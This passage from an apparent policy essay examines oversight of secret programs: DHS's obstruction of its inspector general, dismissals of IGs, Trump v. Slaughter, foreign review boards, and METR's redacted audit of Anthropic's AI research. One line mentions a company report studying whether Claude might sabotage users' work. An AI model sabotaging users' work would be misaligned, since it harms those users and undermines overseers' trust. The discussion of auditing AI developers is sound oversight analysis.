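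The Inspector General Act gives an IG access to all of a department's records. Cuffari's letter identifies only two exceptions: a law passed by Congress that expressly limits the IG's access, and the secretary's special power over sensitive inquiries. The department relied on neither. Its general counsel, James Percival, instead asked for more justification under a framework of "six distinct variables" and suggested that the IG wanted to go on fishing expeditions. Cuffari said the framework had no basis in the act.

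Kristi Noem, then the secretary, denied on March 4 that she was obstructing him, as the Associated Press' *Noem defends Homeland Security Department in post-shooting appearances before Congress* (2026) reports. She told the House Judiciary Committee that Cuffari could see anything in the department if he supplied a "scoping memo" explaining what he wanted. A story from The Hill, reposted as QOSHE's *Noem denies blocking investigations, as inspector general says he’s been 'systematically obstructed'* (2026), gives the department's main legal argument, which is that people may see classified information only if they need to know it, and that much of what is on the department's classified servers belongs to other agencies.

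That argument fails for the two compartments, because their owners had agreed to let the IG in. It also does little to explain why ICE closed an immigration database that his staff had used for a decade. Cuffari says his office already tells the department the subject, scope and objective of every audit in writing. Criminal investigations are different because a memo could warn the suspects. Mark Greenblatt, a former IG of the Interior Department, told The Hill that he had never heard of an IG providing such a memo for an investigation.

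The department has a better case against standing access. Anyone who has it can look up thousands of people without giving a reason, and a stolen password could expose them all. But the department could keep a log of the IG's searches and let an outside reviewer inspect it, which would discourage misuse without telling officials whom the IG was investigating.

Cuffari is an imperfect witness. In 2024 a committee made up mostly of other inspectors general found that he had abused his authority and committed substantial misconduct, according to Government Executive's *Homeland Security Department is stonewalling watchdog investigations, GOP senator alleges* (2026). Most of the findings concerned an outside investigation into former employees who had questioned his qualifications. The committee recommended action "up to and including removal", but President Biden did not discipline him.

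These findings are a good reason to doubt Cuffari's judgement, but the letter depends on it very little. It gives a date for each request, and Noem and Percival mostly defended their conditions instead of denying that they had imposed them. Cuffari also took office in Trump's first term and kept his post through the dismissals of January 2025, so his warning is harder to dismiss as partisan.

### Cancelling the inquiry

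The homeland security secretary's special power over sensitive inquiries comes from section 417 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, which dates from 2003. The text, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Special provisions concerning the Department of Homeland Security*, covers audits and investigations that require sensitive information about intelligence, ongoing criminal cases, undercover operations and several other subjects. The IG does this work under the secretary's "authority, direction, and control". The secretary may forbid the IG to start or finish it if she determines this is necessary to prevent disclosure of the information, preserve national security or prevent significant harm to the country's interests.

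She must then give the IG her reasons in writing within seven days. Within 30 days of receiving them, the IG must send them to Congress and say whether he agrees.

Such a power is defensible because a badly timed audit could expose an undercover officer or damage a prosecution, and the secretary is responsible for protecting both. But the listed subjects cover much of the work of a department of police and border officers, and the secretary could use the power to stop an inquiry into her own conduct.

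No secretary had ever invoked section 417, according to Senator Tammy Duckworth (2026), who wrote to Noem on February 5 after meeting Cuffari. Percival had nevertheless reminded the IG's office of it repeatedly, then asked for a list of every open audit, inspection and investigation, including criminal ones. Percival replied that nobody was trying to halt anything and that he wanted the list so Noem could judge "whether it might ever be appropriate to exercise that power". Greenblatt (2026), the former Interior IG, called the department's behavior "a shot across the bow" in *Statement on DHS Inspector General Threats*.

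Percival's explanation makes some sense, since a secretary cannot stop an inquiry she does not know about. But the department already receives notice of audits and inspections, so the list would mainly have added criminal investigations, which sometimes concern people close to the secretary.

Duckworth suspected that the reminders had already worked. She pointed out that the IG had been slow to investigate after Border Patrol agents killed Alex Pretti, an American citizen, in Minneapolis. The timing is suggestive, but that winter Cuffari also opened reviews of how ICE investigates allegations of excessive force and how the department determines whether people it detains are citizens. A thoroughly intimidated IG would probably have avoided both subjects, though a review of procedures is less dangerous to a secretary than an investigation of a particular killing.

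A more basic problem is that section 417 requires notice to Congress only if the secretary formally uses it. The department stalled inquiries by refusing access without invoking the section, so it gave no formal reasons and no deadline began. Congress learned the details because Cuffari chose to write to it.

### Restricting who may read the report

In 2025, Cuffari's staff sent undercover investigators through airport checkpoints with simulated weapons and explosives. According to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, they found serious weaknesses and questioned whether the scanners could detect threats hidden in shoes, which the department had recently let passengers keep on.

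The department classified a key finding as Top Secret and let only 13 people see it: three members of Congress, two of the IG's employees, seven from the department and one from the Executive Office of the President. Anyone else needed Noem's written permission. By comparison, eight congressional leaders attend even a restricted briefing on covert action.

The list also left out the leaders of TSA, which runs the checkpoints. From September 18, 2025, the auditors could not discuss the substance of the finding with the agency that would have to fix the problem. They issued the final report on November 1. The department had 90 days to say whether it agreed and what it would do, but it did not reply. Cuffari sent letters in December, February and March, and asked Noem to lift the restriction. She had testified that the department had already carried out all the recommendations, but on March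 4 he wrote that his office had received no evidence of this.

The legal defense is strong for withholding the finding from the public, because instructions for getting a bomb past a scanner are a proper secret. But it does not explain why TSA's leaders could not read the finding. Keeping it from them prolonged the danger that made it secret. The finding also reflected badly on a popular policy, which gave the department a motive to hide it, although the known correspondence does not show that this was the reason.

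Whoever sets up an overseer should therefore separate the right to classify a finding from the right to decide who reads it. The officials who must act on the finding, and the committees that oversee those officials, should receive it automatically if they hold the necessary clearance.

### The department under Mullin

Markwayne Mullin replaced Noem on March 24, 2026. At his confirmation hearing he had promised to cooperate with the IG's investigation of Corey Lewandowski, an adviser who had helped Noem approve contracts without competitive bids, as Zimmermann reported for the Washington Examiner. In April, sources told ABC News (2026) that the IG was examining contracts Noem had handled. In July the IG announced a review of whether the department had broken the law by forcing senior staff into new jobs, according to Federal News Network's *DHS IG investigating reassignments of senior staff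 under Noem*.

This looks like an improvement, but all three inquiries concern Mullin's predecessor, and a new secretary risks little by helping with those. Reopening the databases or abolishing the 13-person list would be better evidence, but it is not publicly clear whether he has done either.

In September, the department disputed a public report on vetting at the agency that handles immigration applications. *Dozens of federal immigration employees stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns* (Newhouse, 2026) describes the findings. The department called it "simply incorrect" to suggest that the employees had held national security positions for years without proper vetting. Both the report and the department's response were public, so readers could compare them.

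Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, wrote to Mullin on November 4 to complain of the department's "repeated refusal to cooperate" with the committee's requests. The letter gave him until December 2 to supply everything outstanding (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026).

### Dismissing the overseer

On January 24, 2025, Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general with identical two-sentence emails that cited "changing priorities". The law has never required misconduct for a President to remove an inspector general, but it has required 30 days' notice to Congress since 2008 and a substantive, case-specific reason since 2022. Trump gave neither the notice nor such a reason.

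Eight of the dismissed IGs sued. On September 24, Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had broken the law, but she did not reinstate them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025). A court orders reinstatement only if the plaintiff would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and Reyes held that being unable to work for 30 days did not qualify. The President could presumably have sent the required notice, waited 30 days and dismissed them again. The notice rule is weak protection, since breaking it has almost no consequences for a President. In October Trump dismissed the IG of the Export-Import Bank, again without proper notice.

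Pasternak, writing for the advocacy group Public Citizen, counts at least 21 dismissals of IGs since January 2025 and finds that several followed unwelcome reports. Trump removed the IG of the U.S. Agency for International Development one day after the IG warned that staff cuts had weakened controls on $8.2 billion of aid. The acting IG of the Education Department lost her post less than two weeks after she told Congress that the department was denying her documents. Intervals this short are hard to attribute to coincidence, even though some of so many dismissals would have followed a critical report by chance. Other IGs could also conclude that criticism had led to dismissals, and those dismissals made Cuffari's letter riskier to send.

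Katz and Alms (2026), in *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'*, found that IG offices in cabinet departments issued 15% fewer audits and about a quarter fewer investigative reports in the first half of fiscal 2026 than the average for the same months of 2020 to 2024. Federal IG offices have lost nearly 1,500 staff since 2024, according to FedScoop, and Pasternak puts the loss at about 12%. These losses could explain most of the fall in audits, but probably not all of the fall in investigative reports. New leaders with ties to the administration may explain some of the rest. Six of the first eight IGs Trump appointed in his second term had held political or policy jobs under him.

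A President can also disable an oversight board without abolishing it. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. That left one member, two short of a quorum, so the board could no longer issue reports as a body. A quorum rule is meant to stop a minority from acting in a board's name, but it also lets whoever controls the vacancies silence the board. Congress could avoid this by letting the remaining members publish under their own names or, if the courts allow it to limit members' removal, by letting members serve until the Senate confirms their successors.

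### What *Trump v. Slaughter* leaves

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court made it much harder for Congress to give overseers removal protection, a legal limit on dismissing them. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court voted six to three to strike down a law that let the President dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, a business regulator, only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case that had upheld the same law.

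Chief Justice John Roberts based the majority's argument on the first sentence of Article II of the Constitution, which gives the executive power to one President. The President cannot do everything himself, so others must exercise that power for him. He can answer for what they do only if he can remove them, which also lets voters know whom to blame. Roberts added that the first Congress had accepted this view in 1789, and that officials whom the President cannot control often end up serving Congress.

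Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied for the dissenters that the Constitution does not mention removal except by impeachment, and that the early debates were far less settled than Roberts claimed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), she also argued that the decision upset a practice going back to 1887, when Congress created the first modern independent agency. On the same day, the Court upheld removal protection for governors of the Federal Reserve because of the bank's distinct history, and she asked why it should be exempt.

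The majority's argument from accountability is weaker for overseers of secret work than for regulators. Voters can read a bad trade rule for themselves, but a President who can dismiss the overseers of a secret program at will controls part of the evidence voters use to judge him. Defenders of the decision can reply that Congress has its own committees and auditors, and that an official nobody can remove may also abuse the job. The findings against Cuffari support the second point. He had himself used a version of the majority's argument in a lawsuit filed by the New Civil Liberties Alliance (2023), in which he and several of his staff argued that the committee investigating him was unconstitutional because the President did not control it.

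*Slaughter* changes less for inspectors general than it might seem, because the law already let the President dismiss them without proving misconduct. The Court did not say whether Congress may still require notice and reasons. Requiring 30 days' notice hardly deprives a President of control, but Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that parts of the opinion are "exceptionally broad". The government will probably argue that "at will" means immediately.

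Congress may still be able to protect two groups of overseers. The first is inferior officers, who work under a superior whom the President can remove. In *United States v. Perkins* (1886), the Court let Congress limit the removal of inferior officers whom department heads appoint. Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth (2026), in *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter*, report that the first judge to consider the question after *Slaughter* held that *Perkins* still stands, in a case about a dismissed finance chief at the Federal Emergency Management Agency. The government argued that *Perkins* protects only officers with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority, and the Supreme Court may well have to decide. The drawback for an IG is that the department head would choose his own investigator. The Constitution also allows courts to appoint inferior officers, which would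 avoid that problem, but *Slaughter* leaves it uncertain whether the President could remove officers whom courts appoint.

The other group consists of overseers who exercise no executive power, a category the majority left open. The Congressional Research Service quotes the Court as saying that an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a mandate from Congress against private parties. A board that only reads government files and reports on them does not do this. IGs have a weaker claim to belong to this group because they also issue subpoenas to private parties and conduct criminal investigations. Congress might therefore make an overseer's tenure safer by giving it fewer powers.

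### Comparing the remedies

The opinion in *Slaughter* cites a passage of *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that supports a different solution, having the legislature appoint the overseer. There the Court accepted that officials appointed by Congress may investigate and inform, as a congressional committee can, but held that they may not enforce the law. Such an overseer would be outside the President's control, but also outside the department, with no staff in the building and no daily contact with the people who keep the records. The majority party could also appoint someone who would never embarrass a President of the same party. Requiring the leaders of both parties to agree would reduce that risk, though they might choose someone harmless or leave the post empty.

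Fixed funding can protect overseers from quieter pressure on their budgets, but only if the money is paid out. In the fall of 2025 the administration withheld money that Congress had approved for the council that coordinates inspectors general, and several IG websites went offline, MeriTalk reported. Some of those sites carry the forms that whistleblowers use to file complaints. The White House released part of the money after protests from Congress. A fixed budget alone would not have prevented this, because Congress had already approved the money. The law would also have to pay it out automatically, without the White House budget office's consent.

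A multiyear budget would also help. The department's funding had lapsed when Cuffari wrote his letter, and he had paused his efforts to settle further access disputes until funding resumed.

An IG is badly placed to enforce access in court. The Inspector General Act does not let IGs subpoena federal agencies, judges are reluctant to settle disputes between two officials of the same branch, and the President could dismiss an IG who sued. Congress would do better to give a committee the right to sue on the IG's behalf. Even then, the case could take too long, since Reyes took eight months to rule that the dismissals were illegal. Courts are most useful when an official has no discretion left. If the owner of a compartment has approved an overseer's admission, a judge could order the department to complete the formality and would not need to read any secrets or second-guess any classification.

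Automatic notice to Congress is the easiest remedy and the least likely to conflict with *Slaughter*, because it leaves the President free to dismiss anyone. Cuffari had to base his letter partly on a reporting rule in a spending law that had technically expired, as he admitted in a footnote. A permanent rule could require the IG to report every request for records that an agency has not met within 30 days. Under such a rule, Congress would have heard about the counterintelligence database in May 2025, ten months before Cuffari's letter. The notice could name the database without identifying any suspects. Section 417 needs a similar change, so that the seven days begin when an official blocks an inquiry, whether or not the secretary has formally invoked the power.

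Notice helps only if someone in Congress is willing to act on it. When Cuffari's letter arrived, Thom Tillis, a Republican senator from North Carolina who was not running for reelection, told Noem that she was stonewalling and threatened to hold up Senate business until she answered.

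## Using expert boards and outside auditors

An inspector general works within one agency, and legislative committee members have party ties. Where this is a problem, a legislature can assign oversight to a standing board of experts outside the agency. A board is most useful when several agencies run a program together or when a program rests on a disputed reading of the law. Few politicians have time to learn how a surveillance system sorts emails, and inspectors general have tended to avoid constitutional questions.

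A board is poorly suited to deciding whether a country should have a program at all, because nobody elected its members. It is also poorly suited to investigating crimes, which takes investigators who can compel witnesses to talk. A board needs its own secure offices and staff with security clearances, it can take years to start work, and most boards can only make recommendations. The people who know most about secret surveillance have often worked for the agencies that carry it out, so whoever appoints the members has to give up some expertise to get a board that is more independent of those agencies.

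The other big decision is when the experts should act. Experts who approve an operation in advance can prevent harm, but they see only a plan and share the blame if it goes wrong. Reviewing the operation afterwards lets them see what officials did, but it may be too late to prevent harm.

### The American board's two reviews

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has five members, no more than three of them from the same party. It may read any executive agency's classified records that bear on its work and interview officials, but it must ask the Attorney General to subpoena anyone outside the government. It had a handful of staff in 2014 and has never had more than a few dozen. From 2008 to 2012 it had no members at all, and its first full-time chair, David Medine, took office in May 2013, just before Edward Snowden's disclosures. In 2014 the board reviewed two programs that those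 disclosures, rather than its own work, had brought to light.

It examined both programs in the same way. The members took classified briefings, held public hearings, described each program step by step, compared it with the statute, and tested the agencies' claims of success against the details of individual cases. They published a long report on each, with the members' disagreements attached.

The January 2014 report on bulk telephone records found that the program did not fit the law it relied on. The records had no connection to any particular investigation when the NSA collected them, and calling all of them "relevant" left the word with hardly any meaning. The orders made companies hand over new records every day as customers made calls, but the majority read the law as covering only records that a company already had. The law also let the FBI, not the NSA, obtain records. The surveillance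 court had approved the program in 2006, but until 2013 no judge had written an opinion explaining why it was legal.

The agencies had credited the two programs with contributing to 54 counterterrorism cases, 12 of which involved the telephone records. The most impressive of the 12 concerned a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to al-Shabaab, a Somali militant group. He was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him without the records. Three members voted to end the telephone records program. The other two, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, thought that the government's reading of the law was reasonable and that the program was worth keeping with stricter limits.

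In July the board reported on Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which let the government, with help from American companies, collect the emails and calls of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each target. The program had about 89,000 targets in 2013. This time all five members agreed that the statute authorized the core of the program and that it was valuable. In about 30 cases, the government had first learned of a suspect or a plot through the program. In 2009, for example, the NSA was monitoring an al-Qaeda email account in Pakistan when someone in the United States wrote to ask about making explosives. The FBI identified the writer as Najibullah Zazi, who was preparing to bomb the New York subway.

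The agencies chose the examples for both programs, which made the evidence against the first program stronger than the evidence for the second. If none of an agency's 12 best cases holds up, it probably has no better ones. But if some of its best cases do hold up, they show only that the program sometimes works, and are little help in judging how often it works or how much it harms privacy.

The two reports still show why a board can be useful. Together they gave readers reason to doubt that the members were either protecting the NSA or hostile to surveillance, since the January report went against the agency and the July report largely supported it. Anyone who distrusted both reports could check the legal reasoning against the published statutes. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, did so and rejected the July report, partly because the board had accepted that the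 NSA could scan internet traffic inside the United States without a warrant.

The July report found no sign of deliberate abuse, though it warned that the FBI did not count how often it searched the collected data for information about Americans. But a court opinion unsealed in 2023 described more than 278,000 improper FBI searches, some of them about people arrested at protests. The board had also asked the NSA for figures on how many Americans' communications it was sweeping up, but in 2017 the Director of National Intelligence said that a reliable estimate was not feasible. When the board returned to the program in September 2023, it split three to two along party lines over whether the FBI should need a court's permission to read the results of its searches for information about Americans.

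A board that can only make recommendations has to wait for others to act. Congress took more than a year to end the collection of telephone records after the board recommended it, and the dismissals of January 2025 left the board without the quorum it needed to make further recommendations.

### Approval in advance, review afterwards

In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 normally requires a judge to approve a minister's warrant for intrusive surveillance before it takes effect. In an emergency, the warrant can take effect first, and a judge decides within three working days whether to approve it. The judges, about 15 of them, work under the Investigatory Powers Commissioner. The Commissioner's office also has roughly 50 staff, including inspectors who later visit the agencies to examine their records and systems. The agencies must by law give the inspectors whatever information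 and help they need.

Such a veto depends on the judges being given accurate information, as the office's best-known case shows. In early 2019, MI5, the domestic security service, told the Commissioner that in one of its computer systems it could not be sure it was deleting intercepted data on time or controlling who copied it. Adrian Fulford, then the Commissioner, concluded that MI5 had undoubtedly been handling the data unlawfully. The judges had been approving warrants based on assurances that were untrue. A special court, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, later found that the failings went back to 2014.

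The inspectors deserve credit for their follow-up, since MI5 had to change its systems and satisfy them before the judges would relax. But they learned of the problem from MI5, years after people inside it had begun to worry. A judge can test whether the argument in a warrant application is sound, but somebody has to inspect the computer holding the data to find out whether it deletes anything.

The Dutch split approval and review between two bodies. Since 2018, a three-member board, the TIB, has had to approve the use of powers such as hacking and interception after the minister has signed, and its refusal is final. Two of its members must have long experience as judges, and the third is a technical expert. The older review committee, the CTIVD, checks what the intelligence services then do. It has direct access to their systems and can question their staff. Both bodies are small, and the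 larger, the CTIVD, has only a few dozen people.

This avoids a weakness of the British design, in which inspectors may have to criticize operations that their own colleagues approved. The separate review has also had results. In June 2022, after a complaint from the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, the CTIVD's complaints department ruled that the services had kept five bulk datasets for too long and had to destroy them. The ruling was binding, unlike most reviewers' findings. The datasets covered millions of people, most of whom were of no interest to any intelligence service.

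Separate bodies can also leave gaps in oversight, or be played off against each other. The services complained that the TIB demanded more detail than they could know before entering a foreign network, and the government proposed moving part of the work to the CTIVD, which would monitor such operations as they ran. The TIB's technical member, Bert Hubert, resigned in September 2022 because he thought the change would leave little use for his expertise. Parliament still passed the change in a temporary law, in force since July 2024, though the law also gave the CTIVD the power to halt an operation. The government had a reasonable case, because hackers change plans as they go. But an expert who can resign and explain why in public can usefully warn the public of a problem, and few inspectors general or legislators on a secret committee could do so as easily.

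Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, founded in 2019, has the broadest remit. It has fewer than 100 staff, but may examine national security work in any federal department and read everything, including legal advice, except cabinet secrets. A separate Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge, approves certain activities in advance. In 2020 a federal judge found that the Canadian Security Intelligence Service had sought warrants without telling the court that some of its information probably came from illegal activity. Ministers asked the agency to find out why. In its 2022 report, the agency blamed slow legal advice, poor training and a bad relationship between the service and the Justice Department's lawyers more than any individual. An inspector general confined to either the service or the Justice Department would have had trouble reaching that conclusion.

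The Canadian agency has had less access in practice than the law gives it. It complained for years that the Communications Security Establishment, which intercepts foreign communications, had its own employees retrieve files instead of letting reviewers search its systems directly. The reviewers could not verify that they had received everything. Joseph Cuffari's staff had the same problem with data extracts from the Department of Homeland Security.

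### Companies, states and allies

Legislatures created all these bodies, but other outsiders learn secrets because the government needs their help. Deeks (2020), in *Secrecy Surrogates*, argued that scholars had focused on committees, courts and leakers and overlooked three groups of such outsiders: technology companies, state and local governments, and foreign allies.

Deeks starts with the threats the United States now faces. Hostile governments break into company networks and interfere in elections, so the people who know most about the targets, and in some cases control them, work outside the federal government. Officials therefore have to share intelligence with them. A security company that has studied the same break-in can see that an official account of it is wrong. An ally with its own spies can ask for better evidence, and several governments resisted Washington's campaign to keep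 equipment from Huawei, the Chinese manufacturer, out of their telephone networks. A state that runs its own elections can object to a federal plan for protecting them, though Deeks concedes that there were few public examples of this. These partners can object without leaking anything, by arguing in private, refusing to take part or going to court.

These groups have mixed motives. A company wants the intelligence it will act on to be accurate, and wants the program to be legal because customers may sue, but it may also want government contracts. Deeks accepts that each group has reasons to be lenient with the government, and can check it only as long as the government needs that group's cooperation.

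A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested that condition. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, had held a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million since July 2025, and the military used Claude on classified networks. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company allow every lawful use, and it refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage. Within hours, OpenAI, a competitor, announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

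Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures later that month, finding that the government had probably punished the company for criticizing it in public. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under another statute.

Some of this fits the theory well. The company understood what its product could do with large amounts of data about Americans, much of which agencies can legally buy. It argued publicly without revealing any classified operation. More people probably heard about AI and domestic surveillance from this dispute than from any committee hearing that year. The Pentagon also needed Claude enough to want six months to replace it.

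But the Pentagon could replace it, so the theory's condition fails. A supplier with competitors loses its influence once one of them signs a contract. This form of oversight should last longer where the partner has no substitute. The federal government cannot replace Georgia if the state's election officials object to something, and an ally that hosts a listening station on a particular coast is similarly hard to replace.

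The public also learned little from Anthropic's refusal about what the Pentagon was doing, because the company was bargaining over what the military might do in future and did not claim to have found an abuse. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in either forbidden use, that the law already limited both, and that a private company should not have a veto over lawful military decisions. The last point is serious. Deeks expects surrogates to promote accuracy, accountability and legality, whereas Anthropic wanted limits stricter than the law. People who admire the company's two conditions might think differently about a supplier that refused to help defend Taiwan, for example. A refusal is most useful to the public if it puts the question before a legislature, which can write the limit into law or reject it.

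### An auditor inside an AI company

Anthropic has begun to give outsiders access to its secrets in an arrangement much like proxy publicity. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators are therefore to see the private information and share their evidence and conclusions. In October 2026 the company announced that it was giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the team had six members and that the company could not veto what they published. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) pointed out that the company could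 still require redactions.

The first large result appeared on November 5. METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters because a company whose models help build their successors may improve them faster than anyone can check them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the work. Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held some fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

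Readers could not check much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for the conclusions. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, and say whether its findings depended on the removed material. It also printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

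This right to disclose the cuts matters more than it may seem. In the worked example, if an agency can secretly block half of an honest overseer's alarms, silence leaves a 14.3% chance of abuse. If the overseer may always announce that the agency has blocked an alarm, silence without such an announcement leaves only a 7.3% chance, the same as without censorship, and an announcement is as worrying as the alarm would have been. Real notices are harder to interpret, because a company also has innocent reasons to hide its methods from competitors. Still, readers of METR's assessment know roughly where the cuts are. Readers of the third review of the FBI's national security letters did too, because the inspector general had protested in a footnote.

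METR could also compare what Anthropic wrote in private with what it published. In its public report that August, the company acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was not false, and Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but readers of the public report alone could not have known how close the estimate was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of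 catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR had done this kind of review before. In 2025 it read both the redacted and the unredacted drafts of a company report on whether Claude might sabotage its users' work. METR (2025) records that it asked for more private evidence and that both documents were revised several times. For a similar report on a later model, METR (2026) assessed the redactions against four criteria, beginning with their scope. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on automated research and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and loosely worded staff survey. METR was let in again a few months later, which gave it some reason to think that it would not lose access for being critical.

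That access is still a favor, however. Midway through the November assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. Bot Mutiny also reports METR's admission that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Disclosing this was right, but job offers from the organization under review are a familiar temptation for overseers with rare skills, and the high salaries at AI companies add to it.

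Each outsider given access to secrets is another target for thieves. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key to some public models earlier in the year and later probed its systems. Neither incident is known to have exposed a company's secrets, but a developer looking for a reason to restrict outsiders' access could cite them.

### Who picks, pays and edits

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord had no dates at first, but the companies met the administration's AI task force in December and set some. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem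 Post, reports that they promised to set up internal safety teams and engage outside auditors by December 31. They will also aim to have an independent committee of each company's board review compliance by January 31, 2027.

A company could keep its promise to hire auditors by signing a contract as late as December 31. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A board committee that meets a month after the signing may therefore have only the company's own account to review. The Director of National Intelligence chairs the task force and oversees agencies that have their own reasons to want the most capable models quickly.

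The arrangements differ most in who controls the overseer:

| Overseer | Who picks it | Who pays | Who edits what it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| American privacy board | President, with the Senate's consent | Congress | Agencies remove classified passages |
| British Commissioner | Prime Minister, on the advice of senior judges | Home Office | Prime Minister may remove passages |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR; Anthropic supplied free use of its models | Anthropic redacts, and METR may disclose that it did |
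| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | No common standard |
| Auditors under the Accord | Each company | Probably each company | No published rule |

Government oversight bodies are not fully independent either, since the people they oversee, or those people's superiors, appoint their members and can redact their reports. But legislation sets out who may do what, and a British commissioner who finds fault with MI5 does not need a contract renewed the next year.

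The consulting firm Accenture has the most awkward position. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture will place evaluators inside Anthropic to attack its newest models and test their safeguards, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic says an evaluator needs financial and operational independence. It acknowledged in the same announcement that the money ought to come from a pool or from the government, but said neither source existed yet. Disclosing the problem does not make Accenture less dependent, but it gives readers a reason to discount a favorable verdict.

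Financial auditing faced a similar conflict of interest a generation ago. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress found that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had been earning about as much from advising the company as from checking its accounts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required a committee of independent directors to hire the auditor, barred audit firms from selling many other services to their audit clients, and created a board to inspect auditors, funded mainly by a levy on listed companies. The law reduced the conflict but did not end it, because companies still pay for their own audits.

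Governments could adapt this to AI companies fairly easily. The companies would pay into a common fund in proportion to their spending on computing, and a public body would assign the auditors and replace them after a fixed term. It would be better still if auditors were free to report when a company ends a line of inquiry it had agreed to, as Anthropic did with the check on computing power, and what reason the company gave.

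Editing is harder, because some redactions are justified and the company knows best which ones. METR's terms are a sensible minimum, and the Accord's auditors should have them in writing before they start. A stronger rule would let the company propose cuts only on listed grounds, such as a real danger of misuse. Disputed cuts would go to someone who has seen the full text and works for neither side. The rule would have to cover conclusions as well as evidence. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely in November, but an auditor without that right in its contract might be able to publish only that it had been hired.

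## Reporting on secret programs in the press

Committees, inspectors general, boards and auditors see secrets under rules set by others, and those rules usually limit what they may publish. Journalists have no such rules. They see only what their sources show them, but they choose their own subjects and can tell everyone at once what they find. Those subjects have included AI software for picking military targets and finding immigrants.

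The press is therefore much better at raising alarms than at showing that a program is sound. Suppose newspapers expose 10% of seriously abusive programs and wrongly condemn 1% of sound ones. If 20% of programs are seriously abusive, as in the worked example, a story alleging serious abuse raises the probability that a program is abusive to 71%, but the absence of a story lowers it only to 18.5%. Readers also cannot tell whether a newspaper that has published nothing has found nothing or is withholding what it found.

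### What an editor does with a secret

An editor first has to find out whether the story is true, which is harder than usual because the people who know may be committing a crime by discussing it. A document is generally better evidence than someone's memory, though it may be out of date or describe a plan that nobody carried out. A second source, like a second overseer, adds little unless their information is independent of the first's.

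Reporters then usually ask the government for its objections to the story. Officials may correct a mistake or point out a danger that no outsider could have foreseen. Asking also helps to confirm the story, since officials seldom plead with an editor to suppress something false. But they may use the time to ask a court to block publication. In the United States they would probably lose, because in 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers. British courts are more willing to block publication. Britain also has a committee of officials and journalists that advises editors on what might damage national security, but editors are free to ignore its advice.

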